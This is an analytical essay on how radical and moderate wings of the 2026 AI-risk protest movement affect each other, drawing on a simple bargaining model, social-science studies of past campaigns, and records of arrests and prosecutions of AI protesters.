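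Turnout varied widely that autumn. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters at a technology conference. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives figures for two larger events.

| Date | Protest | Approximate turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2026 | PauseAI's largest protest until then | 300 | PauseAI |
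| September 17, 2026 | Stop the AI Race rally, San Francisco | 24 | Torrez |
| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI rally | 1,000 | Mills |
| December 5, 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | Mills |

Different groups organized the events in the last three rows for different purposes, so the rows aren't good evidence of fortyfold growth followed by a decline. Comparing PauseAI only with itself is fairer, and its record turnout more than tripled but was still small for a national movement. Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK, which organized the December march, also campaigned against data centers and their use of energy, so some of the marchers may have cared little about extinction.

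The movement also became broader. On October 20, activists across the United States called for a freeze on rapid AI development, and some gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The organizers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 18 partners, including AI-risk groups such as Humans in Control, a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. On November 3, Americans voted against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, Political Wire reported. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. The votes are strong evidence that the public was paying attention to data centers, but most opponents opposed them for local reasons.

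The few polls that repeat a question measure what people think of AI, not how much attention they pay to it. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72 percent of people would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62 percent in 2023. In the United States, Quinnipiac University's polls from March and September 2026 show little change in how much harm people expect from AI, but interest in AI could have grown a lot between the two polls without changing those expectations.

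### Where AI risk stands in the cycle

In December 2026, AI risk looks closest to the beginning of alarmed discovery. An insider's warning had drawn wide attention, protests were growing, and organizations with other priorities had joined in. Downs's description of this stage also includes confidence in a quick solution, but there is little evidence of that. In Quinnipiac's September poll, more Americans chose to slow AI development than to stop it, even though the demand to "freeze AI now" sounds simple.

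One can reasonably argue that AI risk is still in the pre-problem stage. In Jain's poll from early summer, very few voters seemed to treat extinction from AI as a leading issue. On this view, the autumn surge mostly involved people who already followed AI, while the public was reacting to jobs and data centers. But the poll predates the surge, so it can't show whether the surge reached other voters.

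The kind of resistance that Downs expected later in the cycle had already begun by August 2025, when investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor AI development and oppose those who don't. But companies can work out what regulation would cost them long before the public does, so their spending is weak evidence that ordinary voters have begun to weigh the costs.

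Another possibility is that AI risk went through a small cycle of public attention in 2023 and that a second began in September 2026. Governments set up new programs during the first burst, as Downs would predict, but Biden's order shows that such gains can disappear quickly. If so, moderates already have institutions to protect, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and more reason to keep their distance from radicals than they would in a first burst of attention.

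Researchers could decide between these interpretations with three kinds of data. The first is a monthly count of searches and articles, counting those about extinction separately from those about jobs and data centers. The other two are survey questions, one about the issue's salience, asked in identical words every few months, and one about whether people would support a pause if it meant losing AI products they use.

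| Placement | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Pre-problem stage | Searches and news about extinction rise only briefly, and few voters name it as a priority |
| Alarmed discovery | Attention and salience keep rising, and support for a pause holds because people have not thought much about its cost |
| Realization of costs | Attention stays high, but support for a pause falls once people hear what they would give up |
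| Second cycle | Attention peaks in 2023, falls in 2024 and 2025 to a level above that of 2022, and rises again in 2026 |

If AI risk is in the alarmed discovery stage, blockades are less useful than they were in 2024, since the news now covers AI risk without them. Moderates would gain more from having a specific bill ready before interest fades. But activists may not accept this reasoning, because they disagree about how much time is left. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which took two decades to win its first major law and had to outlast many swings in public attention. Rehman thinks AI could cause extinction within two years, and someone who believes that has little reason to wait for a better moment.

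## Decision-makers and the moderate groups they can deal with

Activists who think time is short may try to bypass public opinion and pressure decision-makers directly. Even radicals whom most people dislike can produce concessions this way. A company that faces repeated blockades can reach a deal with moderates it doesn't admire if it concludes that the deal would cost less than more blockades.

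### A simple bargaining model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A target, meaning a company or government that activists want to change, settles with a moderate group if

D < sL

D is what the deal would cost the target company, L is the cost of continued conflict, and s is the share of L that the deal would eliminate, from 0 to 1. Suppose that D is $6 million and L is $10 million. A deal that eliminated 70 percent of L would save the company $7 million, so the company would accept. A deal that eliminated half of L would save only $5 million, so the company would refuse. The company breaks even at s = D/L = 0.6. If L were $4 million, the company would refuse even a deal that ended the whole conflict, because the deal would cost more than it saved.

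| Situation | D | L | Share of the conflict that the deal must end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 10 | More than 0.6 |
| Radicals cause less trouble | 6 | 4 | No deal is worth making |
| Moderates ask for less | 3 | 10 | More than 0.3 |
| Radicals turn violent | 9 | 14 | More than 0.64 |

The last row assumes that violence makes both conflict and a deal worse for the target. A deal becomes worse because the target will look as if it is rewarding violence and may invite more. With these numbers, the extra pressure makes a deal slightly harder to reach.

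The target also needs someone to make a deal with. Radicals who refuse to negotiate can do the target a lot of harm, but it can't end that harm through a deal unless there is a moderate group that can discuss details and keep its promises. The moderates must also demand something the target has the power to grant. For example, activists can't get a climate treaty by blocking a local council's roads, because the council has no power to sign one.

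The radicals' pressure has to fall after the deal, which is the condition activists most easily overlook. This can happen even if the moderates don't control the radicals. Some people who joined the blockades may be satisfied with what the moderates won and go home, and reporters and donors may lose interest in those who carry on. But if the radicals want far more than the deal provides, they may continue as before, and a target that expects this has no reason to make a deal.

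A target can also wait for the radicals to tire, or rely on the police. It will make a deal only if it prefers the deal to these alternatives as well as to the conflict.

### When companies bargain with activists

The idea that radicals increase what their targets must concede to avoid conflict comes partly from research on business. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) combined a formal model with an online experiment. Participants took the roles of two companies and two activist groups in a dispute about internet privacy. The confrontational group threatened the companies with a hacking campaign. The cooperative group could endorse only one company, which would then be safe from the campaign, so the companies competed for its endorsement by offering stronger privacy protections.

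The more harm the confrontational group threatened, the more the companies offered the cooperative one. The players' perceptions and attitudes had little effect on the competition. This suggests that moderates can gain from radicals even when the radicals don't make them look more reasonable by comparison.

However, the rules of the game guaranteed that the endorsed company would be left alone, so s was 1 for that company. Baron and colleagues say they meant the experiment to measure behavior within their theory, not to test the theory. Their real examples suggest that this protection is less reliable. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, but in that time a more extreme group, the Animal Rights Militia, attacked two McDonald's restaurants in California. The office supplies chain Staples agreed to work with Greenpeace on protecting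 forests, but the Rainforest Action Network still protested at its stores.

In the experiment, participants also moved money from the cooperative group to the confrontational one, because a stronger threat brought better offers. Donors outside the laboratory could do the same by funding both kinds of group. This would be risky for the moderates if the public found out, since shared funding makes it harder to deny ties to the radicals.

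A company under pressure may also write its own rules. After the Rainforest Action Network targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples, the bank and three others established the Equator Principles, a set of standards for such projects. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries had adopted them. This approach lets companies choose the terms, and moderates may get less than they would have by negotiating.

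### Hydropower licenses and the freedom of regulators

Regulators make many of the decisions that matter to activists, and their freedom to bargain depends on the law. *The Radical Flank Revisited*, Jake Grandy and Shon Hiatt's study of American hydroelectric facilities, tests whether this freedom changes the radical flank effect. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses these facilities, but each state can attach conditions to a license, or delay or block it by refusing to certify that the facility meets the state's water quality standards. California and New York use this power to add restrictions, while laws in Kansas and Indiana prevent regulators from doing so.

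Grandy and Hiatt expected radicals to help moderates where regulators have a lot of discretion, meaning freedom to interpret and apply policy. These regulators have to answer for their decisions because they could have decided otherwise. Protests threaten the agency's reputation, and it can try to end them by agreeing to the moderates' more limited requests. A regulator with little discretion can say that the law left no choice and direct complaints to the legislators who wrote it. Those legislators may worry little about a small group of activists, and can use the protests to portray the whole movement as extremist.

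The data cover 778 license applications between 1987 and 2019. The researchers counted protests reported in newspapers as radical tactics, and formal objections that activists filed during the public comment period as moderate ones. Both occurred in about 12 percent of cases. They measured discretion with an index of 20 kinds of state law that protect property owners against regulation, where more such laws meant less discretion, and split the data at the median.

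Because regulators eventually approved nearly all the applications, the main outcome was how long approval took. The activists wanted to stop or change the facilities, so a longer wait counts as a success for them. The statistical model estimates the logarithm of the waiting time. In the high-discretion data, the coefficient for the combination of protests and objections was 0.641, so the combination multiplied the wait by e^0.641, or about 1.9. In the low-discretion data, the coefficient was −0.401, so the combination multiplied the wait by about 0.67.

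| | High discretion | Low discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 592 | 187 |
| Effect of the combination on the wait | 90% longer | 33% shorter |
| Equivalent for an average wait of 1,695 days | 1,526 days longer | 560 days shorter |
| Range implied by the margin of error | 25% to 189% longer | 4% to 53% shorter |

This is some of the best evidence that a condition can reverse the radical flank effect, because there is a clear effect in each direction and the difference between them is much too large to be due to chance. Across the whole dataset, ignoring discretion, the combination lengthened the wait by about 33 percent, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

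The 33 percent reduction is relative to what protests and objections would have achieved separately, so it does not mean that licenses came faster than they would have with no opposition. The model also estimates the separate effect of each tactic, and objections alone lengthened the wait where discretion was low. Protests therefore seem to have undone some of the delay that moderates could have caused by themselves. The researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at applications that had drawn formal objections and compared those with and without protests.

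The negative result probably depends on few applications, only about 22 if protests and objections coincided at the same rate where discretion was low as elsewhere.

States with many property-rights laws also differ from other states in their politics, so Grandy and Hiatt adjusted for the parties in power and for how environmentally friendly each state's members of Congress were. They also reasoned that an agency has less freedom when it shares a decision with others, so they used the number of state agencies involved in licensing as a second measure of discretion and got similar results. Both checks make a purely political explanation less likely. But the researchers did not observe why regulators acted as they did, so the evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for the proposed reason.

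Delay is also an imperfect measure of whether moderates got what they wanted. One objector in the study asked regulators to protect the river's other uses, and a license granted quickly might do that if it contained good conditions. The analysis shows that companies waited longer, but not whether moderates obtained such conditions.

### Women's rights in Texas and seven other campaigns over property

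Legislators have more freedom than regulators, but they must consider how a concession looks to other politicians and to voters. *Are You One of Those Women?* (McCammon, Bergner and Arch, 2015) studies the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment to the Texas constitution from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. It concludes that conflict between women's groups helped the campaign by producing a positive radical flank effect. One group distanced itself from another to win support from political elites, which helped open a political system that had been largely closed to the activists.

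In the bargaining model, distancing can lower D. A legislator who supports the respectable group suffers less political damage if nobody can accuse him of supporting the radicals. But distancing can also lower s, because a group that has broken with the radicals may be less able to calm them. The Texas findings suggest that the drop in D can matter more when the main obstacle is a politician's reputation.

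Hermine Tobolowsky, a Dallas attorney and the amendment's chief campaigner, gave a different explanation. She had first argued for equal rights before a Texas legislative committee in 1957. In her account, which appears in Veteran Feminists of America's *The VFA Pioneer Histories Project*, many opponents finally voted for the amendment in 1971 because their colleagues were being removed from office by women angry about earlier votes against it. If so, the pressure came from voters, legislators could relieve it by voting for the amendment, and radicals would not have been necessary.

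Both explanations may be partly right, and Tobolowsky had a reason to stress the power of the women she had organized. But her account suggests that moderates may have had enough power to win without the radicals' help, so a concession that follows conflict between radicals and moderates is weak evidence of a radical flank effect.

Radical demands alone can also help moderate ones succeed. *A Radical Demand Effect* (2015), by the same three sociologists, examines how seven states came to let married women own property separately from their husbands. Women often campaigned for the vote at the same time as property rights, and in one state for an equal rights amendment. Lawmakers found these larger demands more threatening and granted property rights partly to steer women away from them. The women made this easier by linking property rights to beliefs that were already common.

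The radical and moderate demands in these campaigns often came from the same women, so the lawmakers were comparing two proposals rather than two organizations. This matters for movements that lack well-known moderate groups, because a lawmaker who can't tell one organization from another can still see that one bill asks for less.

A concession of this kind may be meant to defeat the larger demand. The State Bar of Texas opposed the Equal Legal Rights Amendment, arguing that ordinary laws could deal with discrimination. To support that argument, it helped draft a 1967 law that let married women own and manage property independently, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Texas Equal Rights Amendment*. Campaigners for the amendment could have seen the law as a victory or as an obstacle. It did not stop the amendment, which the legislature passed in 1971 and voters approved in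 November 1972.

### Money for moderate Black organizations

Foundations and other donors can reward moderates without making any concession. In his 1984 article *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, Haines argued that donors did this in the United States between 1957 and 1970. His later book, which Morgan reviews, uses the incomes of seven organizations from 1952 to 1970. The National Urban League was the most moderate, and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) were the most radical. Haines counted only money from outside sources, such as churches, labor unions, foundations, companies, individuals and the government.

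Outside income for the moderate groups generally rose from 1957 on, and income for the movement as a whole rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell for SNCC and CORE.

If donors had simply become more interested in civil rights, all seven groups should have gained. SNCC and CORE, the most radical, lost money instead, which suggests that donors were choosing between them and the moderates. This doesn't show how much new money the radicals attracted to the movement. When a donor moves $1,000 from CORE to the NAACP, a moderate group gains but the movement's total funding stays the same.

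Morgan points to serious problems with the data. Haines had to estimate or do without 46 percent of the outside income figures. It is also unclear how he chose the seven organizations, which did not include the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, even though he attributed much of the moderates' success to fear of those two groups. The size of the effect is much less certain than its overall direction, which could still be right because errors would have to be large and one-sided to create opposite trends for moderates and radicals.

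Records from the Ford Foundation fit the idea that donors deliberately preferred moderates. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation's largest grants in this field in the late 1960s went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, and one of its program officers described the approach as favoring "rational" action. This preference explains which groups received money better than it explains how much the foundation gave in total, since it might have given the same groups as much if SNCC had never existed.

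### Where decision-makers and the public react differently

Neither a foundation nor a company that sells mainly to other companies needs voters' approval, so both can respond to radicals in ways the public would not. This is how the campaign against the Huntingdon animal-testing laboratory could win concessions from businesses while losing public approval. In the bargaining model, L fell when its radicals stopped being a threat.

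Elected officials are in a different position, because a public backlash can make a deal politically damaging for them. They can even gain from the backlash. When radical opponents of abortion burned down clinics, politicians used the violence to discredit moderate organizations as well, according to research that Grandy and Hiatt cite. An unelected regulator in the same state, facing a crowd outside the office, might have preferred to negotiate.

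So the same blockade can help a moderate group with an agency and hurt it with the legislature above that agency. The group would then have to decide which matters more. If legislators can take away the agency's discretion, a concession from the agency may not last.

Public support can also fail to influence decision-makers. In polls, large majorities of Americans favor guardrails for AI. But when Punchbowl News surveyed senior congressional staff in April, few expected AI to be a leading issue for voters. By comparison, 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living, and 74 percent named the economy. A member of Congress whose advisers think this way has little electoral reason to act on AI, even if nearly every constituent would approve. But the surge of attention in September may have changed some minds.

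A protest could help close this gap by persuading staff that voters care, even if it didn't change what voters think. That would require a crowd that a legislator might see as representative of voters. A member of Congress from Ohio would learn very little about Ohio voters from a dozen people blocking a door in San Francisco.

### Who could grant what on AI risk

AI risk activists' demands range from warning labels to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and no single decision-maker could grant all of them.

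| Decision-maker | Could grant | Could not grant alone |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company | A delay of its own next model, outside testing | A pause by its competitors |
| US Congress and the president | Binding rules for American companies, a new agency | Limits on developers in China |
| Several governments together | Shared testing standards, a treaty | Compliance by countries that stay out |

Companies can act fastest. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. This resembles what PauseAI wants, but on a very small scale. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

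Elliot Callender began his hunger strike outside Anthropic a week before the announcement, but Amodei said the delay was for better security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Nobody appears to have reported evidence that the strike or any other protest played a part. A company that already worries about its models has its own reasons to slow down, so the timing alone doesn't show that activists influenced the decision.

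Companies have also asked for limits that would apply more widely. Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants limits on how powerful superintelligence can become, and Anthropic wants development of the most advanced AI paced with safety measures. These positions may be sincere, but they also make commercial sense, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors.

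In the bargaining model, a company's willingness to pause can depend on whether its competitors must pause too. Suppose a six-month pause would cost a company 6 if it paused alone but only 2 if its competitors also had to pause, and continued conflict with activists would cost it 4. The company would refuse to pause alone, even if that ended all the conflict. It might support a rule that bound everyone, provided the rule ended more than half of the conflict. An activist who wants a long pause may therefore gain more by asking companies to support legislation than by asking any of them to pause alone.

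For now, radicals probably do little damage to AI companies. Blocking an office door for a morning harms a company much less than delaying a major AI model would. Dissent among employees could do more damage, because a company can't easily replace its best researchers. Opposition to data centers also costs companies money, but most of it has local causes, so groups that campaign on extinction risk can't offer to end it. In the terms of the model, L may be large in that dispute, but s is close to zero.

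### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most far-reaching proposal in Congress is the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set clear rules and begun to review models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

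The bill thus combines Stop AI's permanent ban with PauseAI's temporary pause. Members of Congress now share the main goals of activists whose tactics many people find extreme. This doesn't show that protest produced the bill. The supporters mentioned in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) are employees of AI companies and other experts. One, an OpenAI researcher, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

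The two sponsors cannot grant the demand themselves. Cappelletti reports that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump had resisted recent calls for more oversight, including some from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also describes calls from both industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI. Unusually, some of the companies that activists target were asking for more regulation than the president wanted.

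The bill could still help moderates, as demands for the vote helped women win property rights. A law that requires independent testing looks mild beside a ban with prison sentences, and a legislator who wants to seem responsive without supporting the ban could vote for the testing law. Casar has moved towards a narrower proposal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that in November he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

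But the comparison with property rights is limited, because women in those states were already making the smaller demand, so lawmakers had something ready to grant. The sociologists also chose states where property laws passed, so their study can't show how often a radical demand leads to nothing. And a testing law passed to stop a ban might leave AI companies free to do what activists fear most.

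### The Paris Call

Governments that want to act before Congress does can cooperate without it. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France, Canada and the Netherlands, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*; Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

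The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. It also calls for prompt results on transparency, incident reporting and verification. Stanciuc reports that the signatories promised mechanisms for shutting models down and outside testing "where appropriate". But they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak.

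Nothing in the declaration indicates that protest led to it. The earlier efforts it lists include the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul and a meeting of the UN Security Council in September 2026, but no demonstrations. Many signatories also have their own reasons to want common standards, since a company that operates in all six countries would rather pass one set of tests than six.

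The weakness of the text may help a moderate group. Companies that have already promised outside testing can't easily call it an extreme demand, so a group such as CeSIA could ask them to name a date and an independent tester. That request has a low D in the bargaining model. It would also do much less than a pause to prevent the catastrophe that activists fear.

### Which moderate groups could make a deal

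The campaign groups' demands differ in how easily a decision-maker could grant them. PauseAI's demand for a pause is clear, but a single company could grant only a small part of it. Humans in Control wants an international agreement, which requires governments that disagree about much else to cooperate. Politicians risk little by signing ControlAI's statement on extinction risk, and their signatures may make a later vote easier to win, but signing does not commit them to a particular law.

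Independent testing, incident reporting and a legal duty to be able to shut a model down are easier to negotiate over, because officials can write them into a contract or statute and check whether companies comply. A regulator whose powers cover only testing can't agree to stop AI development entirely, even if that is the right policy.

Even with a good proposal, moderates on AI risk would struggle to offer companies an end to radical protests. Stop AI wants far more than outside testing, so a company that agreed to testing would probably still face the group's protests soon afterward. Callender is an exception, since Anthropic could end his strike by adding the warning label he asked for.

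## Arrests, prosecutions and other repression

Instead of making a deal with protesters, a company can call the police, and a government can pass a law against them. Repression here means anything that makes protesting harder or riskier, including arrests, jail terms, surveillance, bans and attacks by angry bystanders. It usually falls on radicals first, but it can also help moderates if it backfires, or harm them if it spills over to them.

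Backfire occurs when repression raises support for its targets. Someone outraged that a peaceful protester went to jail may want to help the cause without risking jail herself, and a lawful group lets her do so. Moderates then gain because people think better of the radicals, rather than worse as in the contrast effect. They may not gain, however, since she might donate to the protester's legal defense instead.

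Spillover occurs when repression reaches groups that broke no law. Police looking for the next blockade may read a lawful group's messages, and a law against blockades may be broad enough to cover a vigil. Stigma can also spread, and a donor may leave a charity after seeing its cause in crime reports. Spillover can hurt moderates even when the public supports them, because a volunteer who fears the police may stay home.

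### The conditions for backfire

According to David Hess and Brian Martin's *Repression, Backfire, and the Theory of Transformative Events* (2006), repression backfires only if people see it as unjust and news of it reaches a receptive audience. The shooting in Dili, East Timor, in November 1991 met both conditions. Indonesian soldiers fired into a crowd of mourners and independence supporters while foreign journalists were present, and film reached television audiences abroad. Earlier killings in the territory, which no foreign journalist had filmed, had drawn far less protest.

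Because backfire needs both conditions, their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 million people care about an issue. An arrest becomes known to 20 percent of them, 30 percent of those who hear of it think it unjust, and 5 percent of those who think so go on to help a lawful group. The group gains

1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 3,000 supporters.

If the authorities halve both the share of people who hear of the arrest and the share who think it unjust, the gain falls from 3,000 supporters to 750. If spillover also frightens away 1,000 of the group's existing supporters, the group ends up 2,000 supporters better off without the halving and 250 worse off with it.

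Hess and Martin describe several ways authorities prevent backfire. They can hide what happened, discredit the victims, or present the protesters as the danger. They can also send the matter to a court or an official inquiry, which looks fair and may take long enough for anger to fade, or threaten or bribe people who might speak out.

This part of the theory is hard to test. A trial may calm people because it disguises an injustice or because the authorities acted fairly. If repression doesn't backfire, that alone isn't evidence that someone prevented a backfire.

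Most of the evidence that repression backfires comes from cases of severe violence. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) cites a 1990 study by Karl-Dieter Opp and Wolfgang Roehl as evidence that violent repression can mobilize people, especially when it is widely publicized and looks illegitimate. Wasow's finding that newspapers kept writing about rights when only the police were violent is consistent with this. But severe repression can also leave moderates with nothing to gain, as *Waves of Contention* concluded about the period before and at the peak of a protest wave.

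### An experiment with an angry driver

In May 2023, Last Generation blocked 12 major roads in Berlin during one morning rush hour. Some drivers pulled the activists off the road, and others kicked them. The next month, Joly and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on whether such vigilante attacks, in which private citizens try to stop or punish lawbreakers themselves, win sympathy for the protesters.

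The researchers recruited 1,698 people in Germany through social media and an email list. Participants were 42 years old on average, 67 percent were men, and they leaned further left than the country as a whole. Each read one of three versions of a made-up news report about an unannounced climate protest near the Ministry of Transport in Berlin. Because the ministry has a park on one side and a street on the other, the researchers could add a blockade while keeping the rest of the story the same.

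| Version of the report | Average support for the protesters' actions (1–11) |
|---|---|
| Protesters demonstrate in the park | 8.0 |
| Protesters block the street | 5.9 |
| Protesters block the street and face vigilante violence | 5.6 |

The blockade clearly reduced support for the protesters' actions. The researchers had predicted that vigilante violence would restore some of that support, but support was slightly lower with the violence than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Support for the protesters' demands was about the same in all three groups.

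To test for spillover, the researchers asked how participants felt about climate activists in general, Last Generation and Fridays for Future, and how likely they were to vote for each of Germany's main parties. None of these answers differed reliably between the groups, so neither the blockade nor the violence had a detectable effect on the moderates. But the study could have missed a small effect. With about 566 people in each group and a correction for multiple comparisons, it had only about an even chance of detecting a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, the size Simpson and colleagues found.

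The experiment helps narrow down why the violence did not backfire. Every participant read the report, so the news reached them, and as a group they leaned left. It must be that either they did not think the violence unjust, or thinking it unjust did not make them support the victims. Some may have excused violence by a driver stuck in traffic that they would not have excused from a police officer. The violence was also mild, and the researchers note that for ethical reasons they could not describe the more serious attacks that really happen.

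Green Party voters, whom one might expect to be the most outraged, rated the protesters' actions lower when the report described the violence. This was one exception among eight subgroups, so it may be due to chance. If the effect is real, reading about the violence may have reminded sympathizers how much anger a blockade causes.

Many participants also already had firm expectations. Among those who read about the demonstration in the park, 23 percent later said the activists had blocked a street. One more report may do little to change opinions of a group that had been in the news for months, but this applies less to Stop AI, which most people have probably never heard of.

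### The crackdown on the Huntingdon campaign

The campaign to close the Huntingdon Life Sciences laboratory shows how a radical wing's effect can change as repression grows over years, which an experiment with one news report can't show. According to Rune Ellefsen's *Deepening the Explanation of Radical Flank Effects* (2018), the radicals first helped lawful campaigners by frightening away the laboratory's business partners, but that advantage disappeared once the state cracked down.

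The crackdown also made campaigning riskier. Britain's Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 made it a crime to cause a company a loss, even through a civil wrong such as trespass, to pressure it into dropping an animal-testing laboratory. Parliament passed the law largely because of threats and arson, but a person who sat down peacefully in a supplier's lobby could also be prosecuted under it. In January 2009, a court sentenced seven people involved in the campaign to between four and eleven years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail.

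This crackdown was unlikely to backfire. Public approval had already fallen as the violence increased, so few people were likely to see the prosecutions as unjust. Moderates lost the leverage the radicals had over businesses and gained no public sympathy.

A study of only the campaign's early years would have found that radicals helped moderates, while a study of only its last years would probably have found the opposite. Repression often takes years to build up because police have to investigate and legislators have to draft laws. Citing earlier research on animal rights, Joly and colleagues similarly suggest that disruption may be safest for a movement at the start of a campaign, before legal costs mount and opponents organize.

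### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

The ban on Palestine Action, a more recent British case, combines possible backfire with spillover on a much larger scale. The group mostly targeted defense firms. The government banned it as a terrorist organization in July 2025, after activists broke into the Royal Air Force base at Brize Norton and damaged two planes (Tobin, 2026, *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court*). The ban puts the group in the same legal category as Al-Qaeda (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court*).

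Joining Palestine Action or expressing support for it is now a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. On October 31, 2026, London police arrested 139 people at a protest outside the US embassy, most of them for expressing support for the group, according to *London police arrest 139 people outside US Embassy* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WFTV. Many of the protesters were retirees holding signs that read "I oppose genocide, I support Palestine Action." Defend Our Juries, which planned the protest, counts more than 4,000 arrests since the ban began.

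That is about 250 arrests a month, nearly all of them for something that was legal before July 2025. The police now treat a retiree holding a cardboard sign as a suspect under terrorism law, even though she has damaged no planes. Lawful groups that organize marches against the war in Gaza now also risk police entering the crowd over one marcher's placard.

Al-Monitor concludes that the ban has failed to quell support for Palestine Action. The arrests are good evidence that the ban did not scare off the group's most committed supporters, but weaker evidence that it backfired. Defend Our Juries organizes people to defy the ban openly, so the high number of arrests is partly a result of its strategy, and anyone arrested twice may be counted twice. The figures also don't measure opinion among the other 69 million people in Britain.

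Only surveys from before and after the July 2025 ban could show whether lawful pro-Palestinian groups gained or lost support, and even those would be hard to interpret because the war in Gaza was changing opinion at the same time. The ban may also have helped civil liberties groups more than pro-Palestinian ones, since someone who cares about free speech may object to the arrest of a retiree without changing her mind about Palestine Action or Gaza.

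The two sides have argued over whether the ban is just, which is the question that matters for backfire. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that Palestine Action was not a "non-violent protest group", according to Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026). Huda Ammori, who co-founded the group, argues that only 1 percent of its activities could count as terrorism, The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported. Even if she is right, people may judge the group mainly by the break-in, since that is the action they are most likely to have heard of.

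The courts have not calmed the protests, although Hess and Martin's work suggests they would. Ammori won in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal ruled on June 15, 2026 that the ban on Palestine Action was lawful. Shehadi (2026) reported in *Ban on 'violent' Palestine Action is lawful, UK Court of Appeal rules* that police made dozens of arrests outside the court that day. The Supreme Court heard the case on November 4 and 5 and deferred its verdict. A long case may give anger time to fade, but each hearing also gives supporters a date and a place to gather.

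### Arrests and trials of AI protesters

The authorities have treated AI protesters much more mildly. The table lists four protests that ended in arrests, only two of which were mainly about AI risk.

| Date | Protest | Arrests | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 22, 2025 | Stop AI chains the doors of OpenAI, San Francisco | 3 | Human extinction |
| August 10, 2026 | Students occupy the lobby of OpenAI's building, Washington | 13 | Jobs, water, corporate influence on elections |
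| November 19, 2026 | Protesters block the doors of Anthropic, San Francisco | About 4 | AI that improves itself |
| November 19, 2026 | Protesters block the doors of the Nasdaq site, New York | At least 4 | Retirement savings, military uses of AI |

The first blockade led to the first jail sentence. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, the protesters locked a chain across OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

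The pending case brought Stop AI some publicity. In November 2025, a member of the group's defense team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theater. The next month, Guido Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI, Goldman reported.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. In June 2026, the jury found her guilty of all four charges: trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business over free speech concerns, according to her lawyer in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

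The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could settle her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. She began her sentence on August 14, aged 69. International Business Times UK reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI, but Reichstadter had already spent time in jail before any trial, so hers is more accurately the first known jail sentence.

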